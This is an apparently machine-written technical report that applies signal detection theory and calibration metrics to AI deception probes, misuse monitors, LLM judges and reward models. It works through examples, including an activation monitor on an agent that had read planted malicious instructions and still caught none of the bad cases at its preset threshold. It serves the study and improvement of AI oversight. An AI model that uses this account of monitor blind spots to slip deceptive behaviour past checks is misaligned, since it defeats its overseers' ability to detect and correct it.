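# Separating discrimination from bias when scoring AI monitors, reward models and honesty probes

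## How a detector's score becomes a verdict

Developers of large language models use automatic detectors to check what those models produce. A detector takes a record of a model's behaviour, such as a conversation transcript, and returns a score. A rule then turns the score into a verdict, usually by flagging every case above a fixed value. Some detectors detect lies, some detect attempts at misuse, and some grade the quality of answers during training.

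A detector can fail because its scores do not separate bad cases from good ones, or because the scores separate them well but the cut-off is in the wrong place, so that it flags far too much or far too little. Poor separation calls for a better detector, while a misplaced cut-off only needs to be moved. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure for each problem. *Discrimination* is how well the scores separate the two kinds of case, whatever the cut-off, and *bias* is the detector's overall tendency to flag.

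### Three kinds of detector

A deception probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the long list of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. In the baseline version in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the probability of deception is logistic(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and the logistic function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe must also combine the scores of all the tokens in a transcript, by averaging them or taking the highest. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of this kind at Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. Each probe produces one number from the activations,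 and the system acts if that number exceeds a threshold. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set the threshold for their deception probes at the value that flagged 1% of ordinary, harmless text.

A language model used as a judge or monitor receives instructions plus the transcript or piece of work under review, and writes an output whose form varies. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked for a decision to accept or reject, a confidence rating from 0 to 100, a reason and the evidence behind it. Cooney and colleagues asked their judge to rate from 0 to 10 how sure it was that a model had lied, and counted 8 or more as a lie, a threshold they chose by rule of thumb. The prompted models in the Google DeepMind work return only a decision, without a score. Such a judge still has an implicit threshold, which an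 analyst can infer from how often it flags good and bad cases.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is supposed to be higher for better answers. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to a language model and training it on pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard rule, in which the modelled probability that answer A beats answer B is logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score. Training depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. A score of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning, and training sets no threshold above which an answer counts as good. The natural verdict is a comparison, "A is better than B", based on the reward margin, r(A) − r(B).

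### Two distributions and a threshold

Suppose a monitor scores a large batch of transcripts already labeled as deceptive or honest. The deceptive ones score higher on average, but the two distributions overlap. Any threshold within the overlap will miss some deceptive transcripts and flag some honest ones. The *hit rate* (or true positive rate, in machine-learning papers) is the share of deceptive transcripts that score above the threshold. The *false-alarm rate* (or false positive rate) is the share of honest ones that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

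This picture comes from the study of human perception. Its classic statement is a 1966 book by the psychologists David Green and John Swets, and it has since spread to medical diagnosis, eyewitness testimony and airport security. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) applies it to officers who have seconds to decide whether a bag needs a manual search. Two officers who are equally good at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones can have quite different hit rates if one sends more bags for manual search.

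The simplest model assumes that both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) with the same standard deviation. Two functions then do all the work. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.977. The function z runs the other way, from a share to a number of standard deviations: z(0.84) is 1 and z(0.16) is −1. The two measures are

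d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose good and bad scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, good scores average 0, bad scores average d′, and the detector flags any score above a threshold t. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of good scores above t, is then Φ(−t), and the hit rate is Φ(d′ − t). Applying z, the inverse of Φ, turns these rates into −t and d′ − t. Subtracting the first from the second cancels t and leaves d′, the distance between the averages, which measures discrimination. Averaging the two and changing the sign gives c = t − d′/2, the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages, which measures bias. When c is positive, the threshold lies above the midpoint and the detector is biased against flagging.

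The sign of c depends on what counts as a flag, which differs between papers. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) counts a refusal as a flag, so a low c means the model refuses readily. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts a decision to act as a flag, so a low c means the model acts readily. Because z(0) and z(1) are infinite, the formula fails for some detectors, such as one with no false alarms. The usual fix adds half a case to each count of flags and one case to each total.

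The *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from very high to very low. It starts where the detector flags nothing and ends where it flags everything. When the two score distributions have equal spreads, the curve's equation is hit rate = Φ[z(false-alarm rate) + d′]. Each value of d′ has its own curve, and changing c only moves the detector along that curve.

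The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With equal spreads, the difference between a random bad score and a random good score is also normal, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC, the chance that this difference exceeds zero, is Φ(d′/√2).

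### One monitor at three thresholds

A hypothetical monitor with d′ = 2, and therefore an AUROC of Φ(1.41) = 0.92, scores 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive and 900 honest. The figures below are this report's own calculations and assume that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups.

| | c = −1 | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts flagged (of 100) | 98 | 84 | 50 |
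| Honest transcripts flagged (of 900) | 450 | 143 | 20 |
| Hit rate | 97.7% | 84% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 16% | 2.3% |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| d′ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Moving the threshold from c = 0 to c = 1 raises accuracy from 0.84 to 0.93 without changing the monitor's discrimination. The monitor now misses 34 more deceptive transcripts but wrongly flags about 120 fewer honest ones. Accuracy rises because honest transcripts make up nine tenths of the batch, which is also why a monitor that never flagged anything would score 0.90.

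*Balanced accuracy* removes the effect of the mix by averaging the hit rate with the share of good cases left unflagged, so each group counts for half. On this measure, the same move lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.74. Balanced accuracy still describes only one threshold, and it cannot show which side of the midpoint that threshold is on. Thresholds at c = −1 and c = 1 both give 0.74, but the first flags half of all honest transcripts and the second misses half the deceptive ones. Dong and colleagues found a similar pair in practice when they tested models' decisions about when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples.

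The AUROC has the opposite limitation, since it contains no threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested an activation monitor on an AI agent that had read planted malicious instructions. Its AUROC was 0.92, the same as in the table. Under the equal-spread model, such a monitor should catch about 64% of bad cases at a 5% false-alarm rate (own calculation). At the threshold Gao had fixed in advance for a 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 bad cases. A difference in counting may partly explain the gap. Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts at a task but set the budget over groups of ten attempts, where one alarm on any safe attempt uses up the budget. Either way, an operator who knew only the AUROC would have expected the alarm to work.

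A change to a real system can move both d′ and c, even though the two are mathematically separate. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 language models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Average c was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. Average d′ also moved, from 2.25 under one family of prompts to 2.46 under another. That is not obviously a smaller change, but it was less consistent, because its direction varied from model to model. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, told models that one of two possible answers carried a high risk. In each of three tasks, GPT-5's c went below −0.6 or above 0.6 depending on which answer the prompt named, but in one of those tasks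 its d′ also changed by as much as 41%.

### When the spreads differ

Good and bad scores often have different standard deviations, although we have treated them as equal so far. Under the normal model, plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) turns the ROC curve into a straight line. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation of the good scores divided by that of the bad scores, so equal spreads give a slope of 1. If bad scores vary more than good ones, the slope is below 1 and d′ depends on the threshold.

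Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, give a worked case. The good scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the bad scores 1.5, and the averages lie 1.5 apart. A strict threshold yields 63% hits and 16% false alarms, for a d′ of 1.33. A lenient one yields 95% and 84%, for a d′ of 0.67. (The d′ values are theirs and the rates are own calculations from their settings.) Anyone comparing the two results would conclude that one detector discriminates twice as well as the other, when they are the same detector. The standard correction is

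d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s·z(false-alarm rate)]

With s = 2/3, both pairs of rates give d_a = 1.18. When s = 1, d_a equals d′. Under the normal model, the AUROC is Φ(d_a/√2) for any slope s.

People show this pattern. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 airport officers inspect 128 X-ray images, once deciding as usual and once with instructions to call for a bag search more readily. When the officers flagged more bags, their ability to detect prohibited items fell as measured by d′ but held steady as measured by d_a with a slope of 0.6. This is probably because some prohibited items are much harder to see than others, which spreads out the scores of the bags that contain them. Deceptive transcripts plausibly vary in the same way, from flat lies to careful omissions, but that is a guess until someone measures the slope for a given detector.

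*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested how well the probabilities that three small language models assigned to their own answers separated right answers from wrong ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and as low as 0.52. But these scores measure a model's confidence in its own answers, and a probe or judge that monitors another model may have a different slope.

Unequal spreads matter most at the strict thresholds that monitors tend to need. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.92, the hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate is 37% if good and bad scores spread equally, 56% if bad scores spread 1.5 times as widely as good ones, and 17% if good scores spread 1.5 times as widely as bad ones (own calculation, assuming normally distributed scores). A probe outputs a score for every case, so its developers can try many thresholds and measure the slope. They can't measure the slope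 for a judge that returns only "accept" or "reject", because it yields a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Calculating d′ from one such pair assumes equal spreads, and the result overstates how well a strict detector discriminates whenever scores vary more among bad cases than good ones.

### What "bias" means here

Bias in this sense is the position of the threshold, and c measures it. A positive c is not necessarily a mistake. If each false alarm takes an hour of a reviewer's time, the operator may want a monitor with a high threshold for flagging.

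Social bias means treating groups of people differently, for instance by flagging one dialect more often than another. A monitor could do this and still have an overall c of zero if it were too quick to flag one group and too slow to flag the other. The literature on language models as judges also uses "bias" for a judge's preference for longer answers, the answer shown first, or its own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) plots judges on axes similar to those above, discriminability and bias, but its bias axis measures how far a judge favours its own outputs. Chen and colleagues also distinguish a shift in a judge's threshold from preferences of this kind.

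A reward model's preferences affect both measured bias and discrimination. Suppose the model adds a bonus for length, and length is unrelated to quality. Among long answers alone, the bonus raises the scores of good and bad answers together, which looks like a lower threshold. Across long and short answers together, the bonus is noise that widens both score distributions and reduces discrimination. The word *sensitivity* can also cause confusion, because signal detection papers use it for d′ and medical papers use it for the hit rate.

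We also can't tell from c why a detector is reluctant to say yes. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a certain tool was a wise choice, and most said yes too rarely. They then asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" favoured using it. For four of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "no". The other 12 were still cautious after that preference was subtracted.

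## How calibration metrics mix discrimination with bias

Many systems give a confidence with each verdict. For example, a judge might label a transcript deceptive with 80% confidence. The verdict is a *type-1 judgement*, which is about the world, and the confidence is a *type-2 judgement*, which is about whether the verdict is right. Confidence also has discrimination and bias. Its discrimination is how well it separates right verdicts from wrong ones, and its bias is how confident the system tends to be overall.

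Researchers usually score confidence with calibration metrics, which compare stated confidence with the share of answers that are right. The two most common are expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. *Do LLMs Know What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) argues that both conflate how much a model knows with how well its confidence tracks that knowledge. Cacioli's earlier paper on language models as signal detectors instead criticizes calibration metrics for conflating discrimination with bias. Both criticisms apply to the Brier score, but neither quite fits ECE, and the earlier paper itself acknowledges that ECE does not measure discrimination.

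### Expected calibration error

A system is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Few systems repeat the same number often enough for anyone to check this value by value, so ECE sorts the answers into bins. With ten bins of equal width, a common choice, the first holds confidences up to 0.1, the next those from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. Each bin has an average confidence, conf, and a share of right answers, acc. ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers n in each bin out of N in total:

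ECE = Σ (n/N) × |acc − conf|

A system gets a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of zero if its average confidence matches its accuracy within each bin it uses, even if it uses only one. A system that states its own average accuracy as its confidence every time therefore has an ECE of zero.

Taking the absolute value also hides the direction of the error, so an overconfident system and an underconfident one can have the same ECE. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) therefore also reports a signed gap, the average confidence minus the accuracy. This gap is the calibration measure closest to bias as defined here, but it still rises when the questions get harder and the system's confidence stays the same.

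### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. The modern Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. When the score is applied to confidence in an answer, the event is that the answer is right. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the original values are twice as large as modern ones.

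Suppose that the true chance of rain is q and the forecaster says p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q, so honest reporting gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. ECE is not proper in this sense, because it does not penalize a system that can tell its doubtful answers from its safe ones but states its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

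Brier's paper lists ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions. They score 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale). A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored worse, at 0.42 (0.21). The real forecasts score better because they distinguish wet days from dry ones. Brier noted that close agreement between forecast and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful forecasts are, because the most useful ones tend to be near 0 or 1.

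### Murphy's three terms

The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these ingredients in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the answers by stated confidence. Let P be the confidence stated in a group, a the share of right answers in that group, n its size, and A the accuracy over all N answers. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n/N) × (P − a)²

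resolution = Σ (n/N) × (a − A)²

uncertainty = A(1 − A)

The formula follows from the equation for a single forecast. Within a group, the average squared error is (P − a)² + a(1 − a). The average of (P − a)² over the groups is the reliability term. The average of a(1 − a) is the variance within the groups, which equals the total variance A(1 − A) minus the resolution, which is the variance between groups.

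The name "reliability" is confusing because a high value is bad. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more practical reading. Replacing each stated confidence with the share of answers that were right at that confidence lowers the Brier score by exactly the reliability term, so reliability is the part of the loss that relabelling the confidences could remove. Then replacing all of those corrected values with the overall accuracy raises the score by exactly the resolution term, so resolution is what the system gains by giving different answers different confidences.

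*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the same split to every proper score, including the log loss that developers use to train most classifiers. Siegert explains that the three terms don't add up exactly to the Brier score when confidences vary within a bin, which they usually do.

### A two-model example, and two more

Cacioli's paper on metacognitive efficiency describes two hypothetical models. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time. Model B reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and is right 80% of the time. Cacioli gives no Brier scores and no exact ECE for Model B, so the calculations below are this report's own and assume ten equal-width bins.

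The original two models differ in both accuracy and confidence, so the table adds two models that, like Model A, are right 90% of the time. Model C assigns 100% confidence to 80% of its answers, all of them right, and 50% confidence to the rest, half of them right. Model D assigns 70% confidence to its right answers and 30% to its wrong ones. Type-2 AUROC is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half.

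| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.074 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Uncertainty | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.050 | 0.090 |

Four fifths of Model B's answers have a confidence of 0.95 and are all correct, and the other fifth have a confidence of 0.60 and are all wrong, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. Model A has the better ECE, but Model B has the better Brier score because its resolution equals its uncertainty, which leaves only the reliability term.

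Whether ECE rewards the wrong model, as Cacioli concludes, depends on what the user can do with the answers. A user who has to act on all of them should prefer Model A, which is right more often. Model B is better for a user who can discard doubtful answers, since dropping every answer it marks 60% leaves only correct ones. Discarding answers doesn't help with Model A, because it gives them all the same confidence.

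Models A and C have the same accuracy and an ECE of zero, but Model A's confidence gives no information about which answers are correct, while Model C's gives a lot. In this sense ECE ignores discrimination, but it does depend on accuracy. If Model A moved to harder questions and was right only 70% of the time while still reporting 90% confidence, its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.20, even though its readiness to be confident and its type-2 AUROC would not change.

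ECE can improve when discrimination gets worse. Suppose Model B used its two confidence levels as often as before, but the answers marked 95% were right 95% of the time and those marked 60% were right 60% of the time. Its type-2 AUROC would fall from 1.0 to 0.77, and its ECE would fall from 0.16 to zero (own calculation). Part of Model B's high ECE comes from separating right answers from wrong ones better than its confidence levels imply.

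The Brier score does mix discrimination with bias. Models A and D have the same accuracy and the same Brier score, but one can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, while the other separates them perfectly but assigns them poorly calibrated confidence values. The score also depends on accuracy through its uncertainty term. Even resolution isn't a clean measure of discrimination, because it can't exceed the uncertainty term. Perfect separation gives a resolution of 0.16 at 80% accuracy but only 0.09 at 90%. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) groups the Brier score with ECE as a test of whether confidence matches accuracy, and uses AUROC to measure discrimination. That description of the Brier score covers the reliability term but omits resolution.

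Type-2 AUROC measures only discrimination, not bias. Models B and D both get a perfect score, although Model B is overconfident on average and Model D is underconfident.

ECE and the Brier score can also conflict on real models. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested Llama 3 in several languages. Chinese had the worst ECE (0.42) but nearly the best Brier score outside English (0.196). An ECE of 0.42 implies a reliability term of roughly 0.18 or more, which leaves only about 0.02 for uncertainty minus resolution (own calculation). The paper attributes the conflict to the model's answers being mostly wrong and its confidence uniformly low. A model that is almost always wrong is very predictable, so its uncertainty term is close to zero and its Brier score looks good. The paper advises against interpreting calibration metrics where accuracy is at or below chance.

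Cacioli's real example no longer shows a model with lower ECE but worse discrimination. In the earlier paper, Llama-3 had a lower ECE than Mistral (0.089 against 0.112) but appeared to discriminate less well, with a d_a of 1.39 against 1.97. After a change in binning and a correction to the marking of the answers, Llama-3 also has the higher d_a, at 1.35 against 1.12.

### Rescaling every confidence

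AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same number of points to every confidence leaves it unchanged, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. (This assumes that no values hit the ceiling of 100%, where they would become ties.) Model B's ECE can change substantially while its type-2 AUROC stays at 1.0. Subtracting 20 points from each confidence gives 75% and 40%, and raises ECE from 0.16 to 0.28. Changing the original confidences to 99% and 5% instead lowers ECE to about 0.02.

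Developers use such transformations to repair calibration. *Platt scaling* takes the logit z, the raw score that the logistic function turns into a probability, and replaces it with az + b, learning a and b from labelled examples. *Temperature scaling* is a simpler version that only divides the logits by a constant. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that it leaves classification accuracy unchanged.

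Temperature scaling is simpler, but it can't move a probability across 50% because it only divides the logit by a positive constant. The wrong answers to which Model B gives 60% therefore stay above 50%. With temperature scaling, Model B's ECE can't fall below about 0.14 (own calculation), whereas Platt scaling can bring it close to zero.

*EpiCaR* (2026) describes AUROC as invariant to temperature shifts. This is exactly true when there is one logit per answer, but with several answer options, temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence. For example, a model might give its top option a probability of 0.73 on one question, with nearly all the rest on one other option, and 0.75 on another question, with the rest split equally among three others. Halving the logits lowers these probabilities to 0.62 and 0.50, which reverses their order (own calculation).

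No order-preserving rescaling can help Model A, because it gives every answer the same confidence, and the values would still all be the same after rescaling. Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor discrimination, provided that labelled examples are available. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports models whose confidence separates right from wrong answers well, but whose ECE is high because the confidence jumps to near 0 or near 1. Temperature scaling softens such extremes.

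### When the number has to be true

Calibration still matters, because a user who acts on "80% sure" needs such claims to be right about 80% of the time, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee that.

Suppose a human check costs an operator 1 and an undetected error costs 10. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%, so an operator who takes a model's stated confidence at face value accepts any answer with confidence over 90%. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95% confidence, and was right on 85% of those answers. At that level, the operator expects to lose 0.5 per unchecked answer but actually loses 1.5, which is more than the cost of a check (own calculation). GPT-5.2 had the best AUROC of the six models, 0.88, but AUROC doesn't measure this overconfidence.

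Guo and colleagues give similar reasons. When confidence is low, a self-driving car should rely less on its camera network to detect obstructions and more on its other sensors, and an automated diagnosis should go to a doctor. Calibrated probabilities also let engineers combine the outputs of several systems, such as a speech recognizer and a language model.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of an older design with a modern 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence matched its accuracy. In another network, error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the quality of its probabilities got worse. Rescaling the probabilities can correct this, but the methods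 they used assume that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as later cases. If the cases change, predictions rescaled to 80% confidence may no longer be right 80% of the time.

### Bins and small samples

ECE is flawed even as a measure of calibration, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. The result therefore depends on where the bin edges fall. With two bins instead of ten, Model B's answers at 95% and 60% both land in the upper bin, and its ECE drops from 0.16 to 0.08.

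Expected calibration error (ECE) is more sensitive to the choice of bins with language models because their stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers. In Dai and Wang's tests, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses on a scale from 0 to 100. For the same set of GPT-5.2 answers and confidences on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, ECE was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. It was 0.051 with 10 bins that each held the same number of answers.

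Some of Dai and Wang's other figures are hard to reconcile. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100% confidence on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those, compared with 78% of all questions. If the three test sets are pooled, its AUROC can be at most about 0.57 (own calculation), but they report 0.79. Averaging over quite different test sets could explain some of the gap.

The choice of bins matters less for comparisons within a paper. Dai and Wang found the same ranking of confidence scales at 10, 15 and 20 bins, and in *Beyond the Final Layer* Llama 3's ECE in languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for every bin count from 10 to 25. Comparing ECE across papers is riskier, since one may use ten bins of equal width and another ten bins with equal numbers of examples. Some variants avoid a fixed choice of bins. *ConfidenceBench* adds a smoothed version of ECE without hard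 bin edges, and *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) increases the number of bins for as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

Small samples make ECE noisy and too high. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew 100 subsets at each of five sizes, from 50 to 500 questions, from a dataset of 771, and found that ECE varied far more between small subsets than between large ones. Part of that difference arises because any two subsets of 500 share about two thirds of their questions. ECE is too high because it counts chance gaps between confidence and accuracy as errors in either direction, so they don't cancel between bins. If 190 answers are spread evenly over 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated system will have an average ECE of about 0.09 (own calculation). The average is lower if most answers fall into a few bins.

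That is roughly the situation in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026), which used 15 bins by default and had samples of 187 and 190 claims for two of its three datasets. Most of its ECE values are far above 0.09, so its finding that models' self-reported confidence is badly calibrated is probably right. The lowest values on the 187 claims, between 0.11 and 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral-7B, may not be much worse than a perfectly calibrated model would get, and the differences between them mean little.

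### How recent papers choose

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ECE depends on the bins and that a system with uniformly high confidence can get a misleadingly low ECE when accuracy is high. They still report it because it is easy to interpret and is a standard baseline in earlier work, and they add AUROC to measure ranking. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both metrics for the more principled reason that ECE can be zero while AUROC is 0.5, as with Model A.

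Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, used AUROC rather than ECE to compare a model's stated confidence with the share of repeated attempts that reached the same answer. They argue that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and that the agreement share is coarse, since two attempts can only give 50% or 100%. ECE would mostly have measured these quirks. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) makes a similar point about the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words, which ECE would treat as chances of being correct although they need not be. Del and colleagues found that combining their two signals raised AUROC by about 12 points on average in mathematics. This is good evidence that the combined score ranks answers better, but AUROC doesn't test whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being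 correct.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues instead that AUROC is less interpretable and less useful for deployment. That is true for an operator who accepts every answer above 90% confidence. But an operator who always sends the least confident tenth of answers to reviewers uses only the ranking and can ignore ECE.

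## Type-2 AUROC: does confidence separate right verdicts from wrong ones?

Type-2 AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures how well confidence sorts verdicts for an operator who sends the least confident tenth to a reviewer and wants that tenth to include as many of the errors as possible.

The ordinary, type-1 AUROC instead compares bad cases with good ones. A less accurate system can have more informative confidence, as Model B did in the previous section. But type-1 and type-2 AUROC are not independent. A change in a detector's discrimination or threshold can change its type-2 AUROC, even if the detector uses its information just as well as before.

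### Verdict and confidence in each system

| System | Type-1 judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge or monitor | "Deceptive" or "honest", "accept" or "reject" | A rating given with the verdict |
| Deception probe | Whether the score exceeds the threshold | Distance of the score from the threshold |
| Reward model | Which answer is better (the sign of the reward margin) | Size of the reward margin |
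| Honesty probe used as a confidence signal | The host model's own answer | The probe's score |

Type-2 AUROC can't be computed for a judge that gives verdicts without confidence ratings. If a judge does give ratings, they may be based on less information than the verdicts, or on more if the model keeps reasoning after it commits to a verdict.

The confidence rating can also come from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews studies in which these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did. Agreement between repeated attempts is another option, but it takes more compute. When Del and colleagues tested three reasoning models on science and engineering questions, the average AUROC was 0.74 for a single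 stated rating and 0.76 for agreement across eight attempts.

A deception probe gives only one number, which serves as both verdict and confidence. Its type-2 AUROC therefore depends only on the distribution of its scores, the position of the threshold and the share of bad cases. It adds no evidence about the probe beyond what the type-1 scores already contain.

The same applies to a judge that only rates how sure it is that a model lied. Cooney and colleagues' scale ends at 10 and has its cut-off at 8, so a "lie" verdict can be at most 2 points from the cut-off, while an "honest" verdict can be as many as 8 points away. Most of the confident verdicts will then be "honest" ones, just because the cut-off is near the top of the scale. An analyst could rescale the two sides separately, but that adds an assumption and changes the result.

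An honesty probe's AUROC can be type-1 or type-2, depending on which system is being scored. Suppose a language model answers factual questions and a probe reads its activations. The AUROC for how well the probe's scores separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones is type-1 for the probe, whose task is to classify answers, and type-2 for the combined system of model and probe. This measure only makes sense if the probe responds to whether the answer is true. A probe that detects lying should give a sincere mistake the same score as a sincere right answer, so it could detect lies very well and still be useless as a confidence signal.

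### From ratings to a curve

Suppose a judge reviews 100 transcripts, gets 80 right, and rates its confidence in each verdict from 1 to 4.

| Confidence rating | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong verdicts | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes how to turn such a table into a curve. Each rating serves in turn as a threshold, and verdicts rated at or above it count as "high confidence". The *type-2 hit rate* is the share of right verdicts that have high confidence, and the *type-2 false-alarm rate* is the share of wrong verdicts that do. The two rates at each threshold give one point on the curve.

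| Rating required | Type-2 hit rate | Type-2 false-alarm rate | Verdicts kept | Accuracy of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32/80 = 40% | 2/20 = 10% | 34 | 94% |
| 3 or more | 56/80 = 70% | 6/20 = 30% | 62 | 90% |
| 2 or more | 72/80 = 90% | 12/20 = 60% | 84 | 86% |
| 1 or more | 100% | 100% | 100 | 80% |

If we join the points with straight lines, starting from (0, 0), the area under the curve is 0.75. Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 ways to pair a right verdict with a wrong one. The right verdict has the higher rating in 1,040 of these pairs and the same rating in 320. Ties count as half, so the type-2 AUROC is (1,040 + 160)/1,600 = 0.75.

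The formula for d′ is unsuitable for a pair of type-2 rates because it assumes normal distributions, and the confidence of right and wrong verdicts isn't normally distributed even when the underlying scores are. In *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) calculated this "type-2 d′" for an observer with a d′ of 1 that used all its information. It was 0.40 at one plausible setting of the observer's thresholds and 0.95 at another.

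The area under the curve avoids that assumption, and Fleming and Lau describe it as unaffected by a general tendency to report high confidence. This holds as long as the scale has enough levels. If the judge above gave its top rating to everything it now rates 2 or more, and its lowest rating to the rest, its type-2 AUROC would fall from 0.75 to 0.65 (own calculation), because most right and wrong verdicts would be tied. Dai and Wang found that language models do bunch their ratings this way, so overconfidence can lower a measured type-2 AUROC.

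### The effect of d′

Fleming and Lau give an extreme case, someone who performs at chance. Such a person is right on half the trials, but only by luck, and nothing distinguishes the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. With a d′ of zero, type-2 AUROC has to be 0.5 unless new information arrives after the verdict. Galvin, Podd, Drga and Whitmore worked out the general relationship in 2003 and showed that type-2 AUROC depends on both d′ and the type-1 threshold.

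For equal spreads and a neutral threshold (c = 0), the best possible value has a simple formula. Let A be the ordinary AUROC, Φ(d′/√2), and let p be the accuracy, Φ(d′/2). Assume also that bad and good cases are equally common, so that distance from the threshold is the best available measure of confidence. Then

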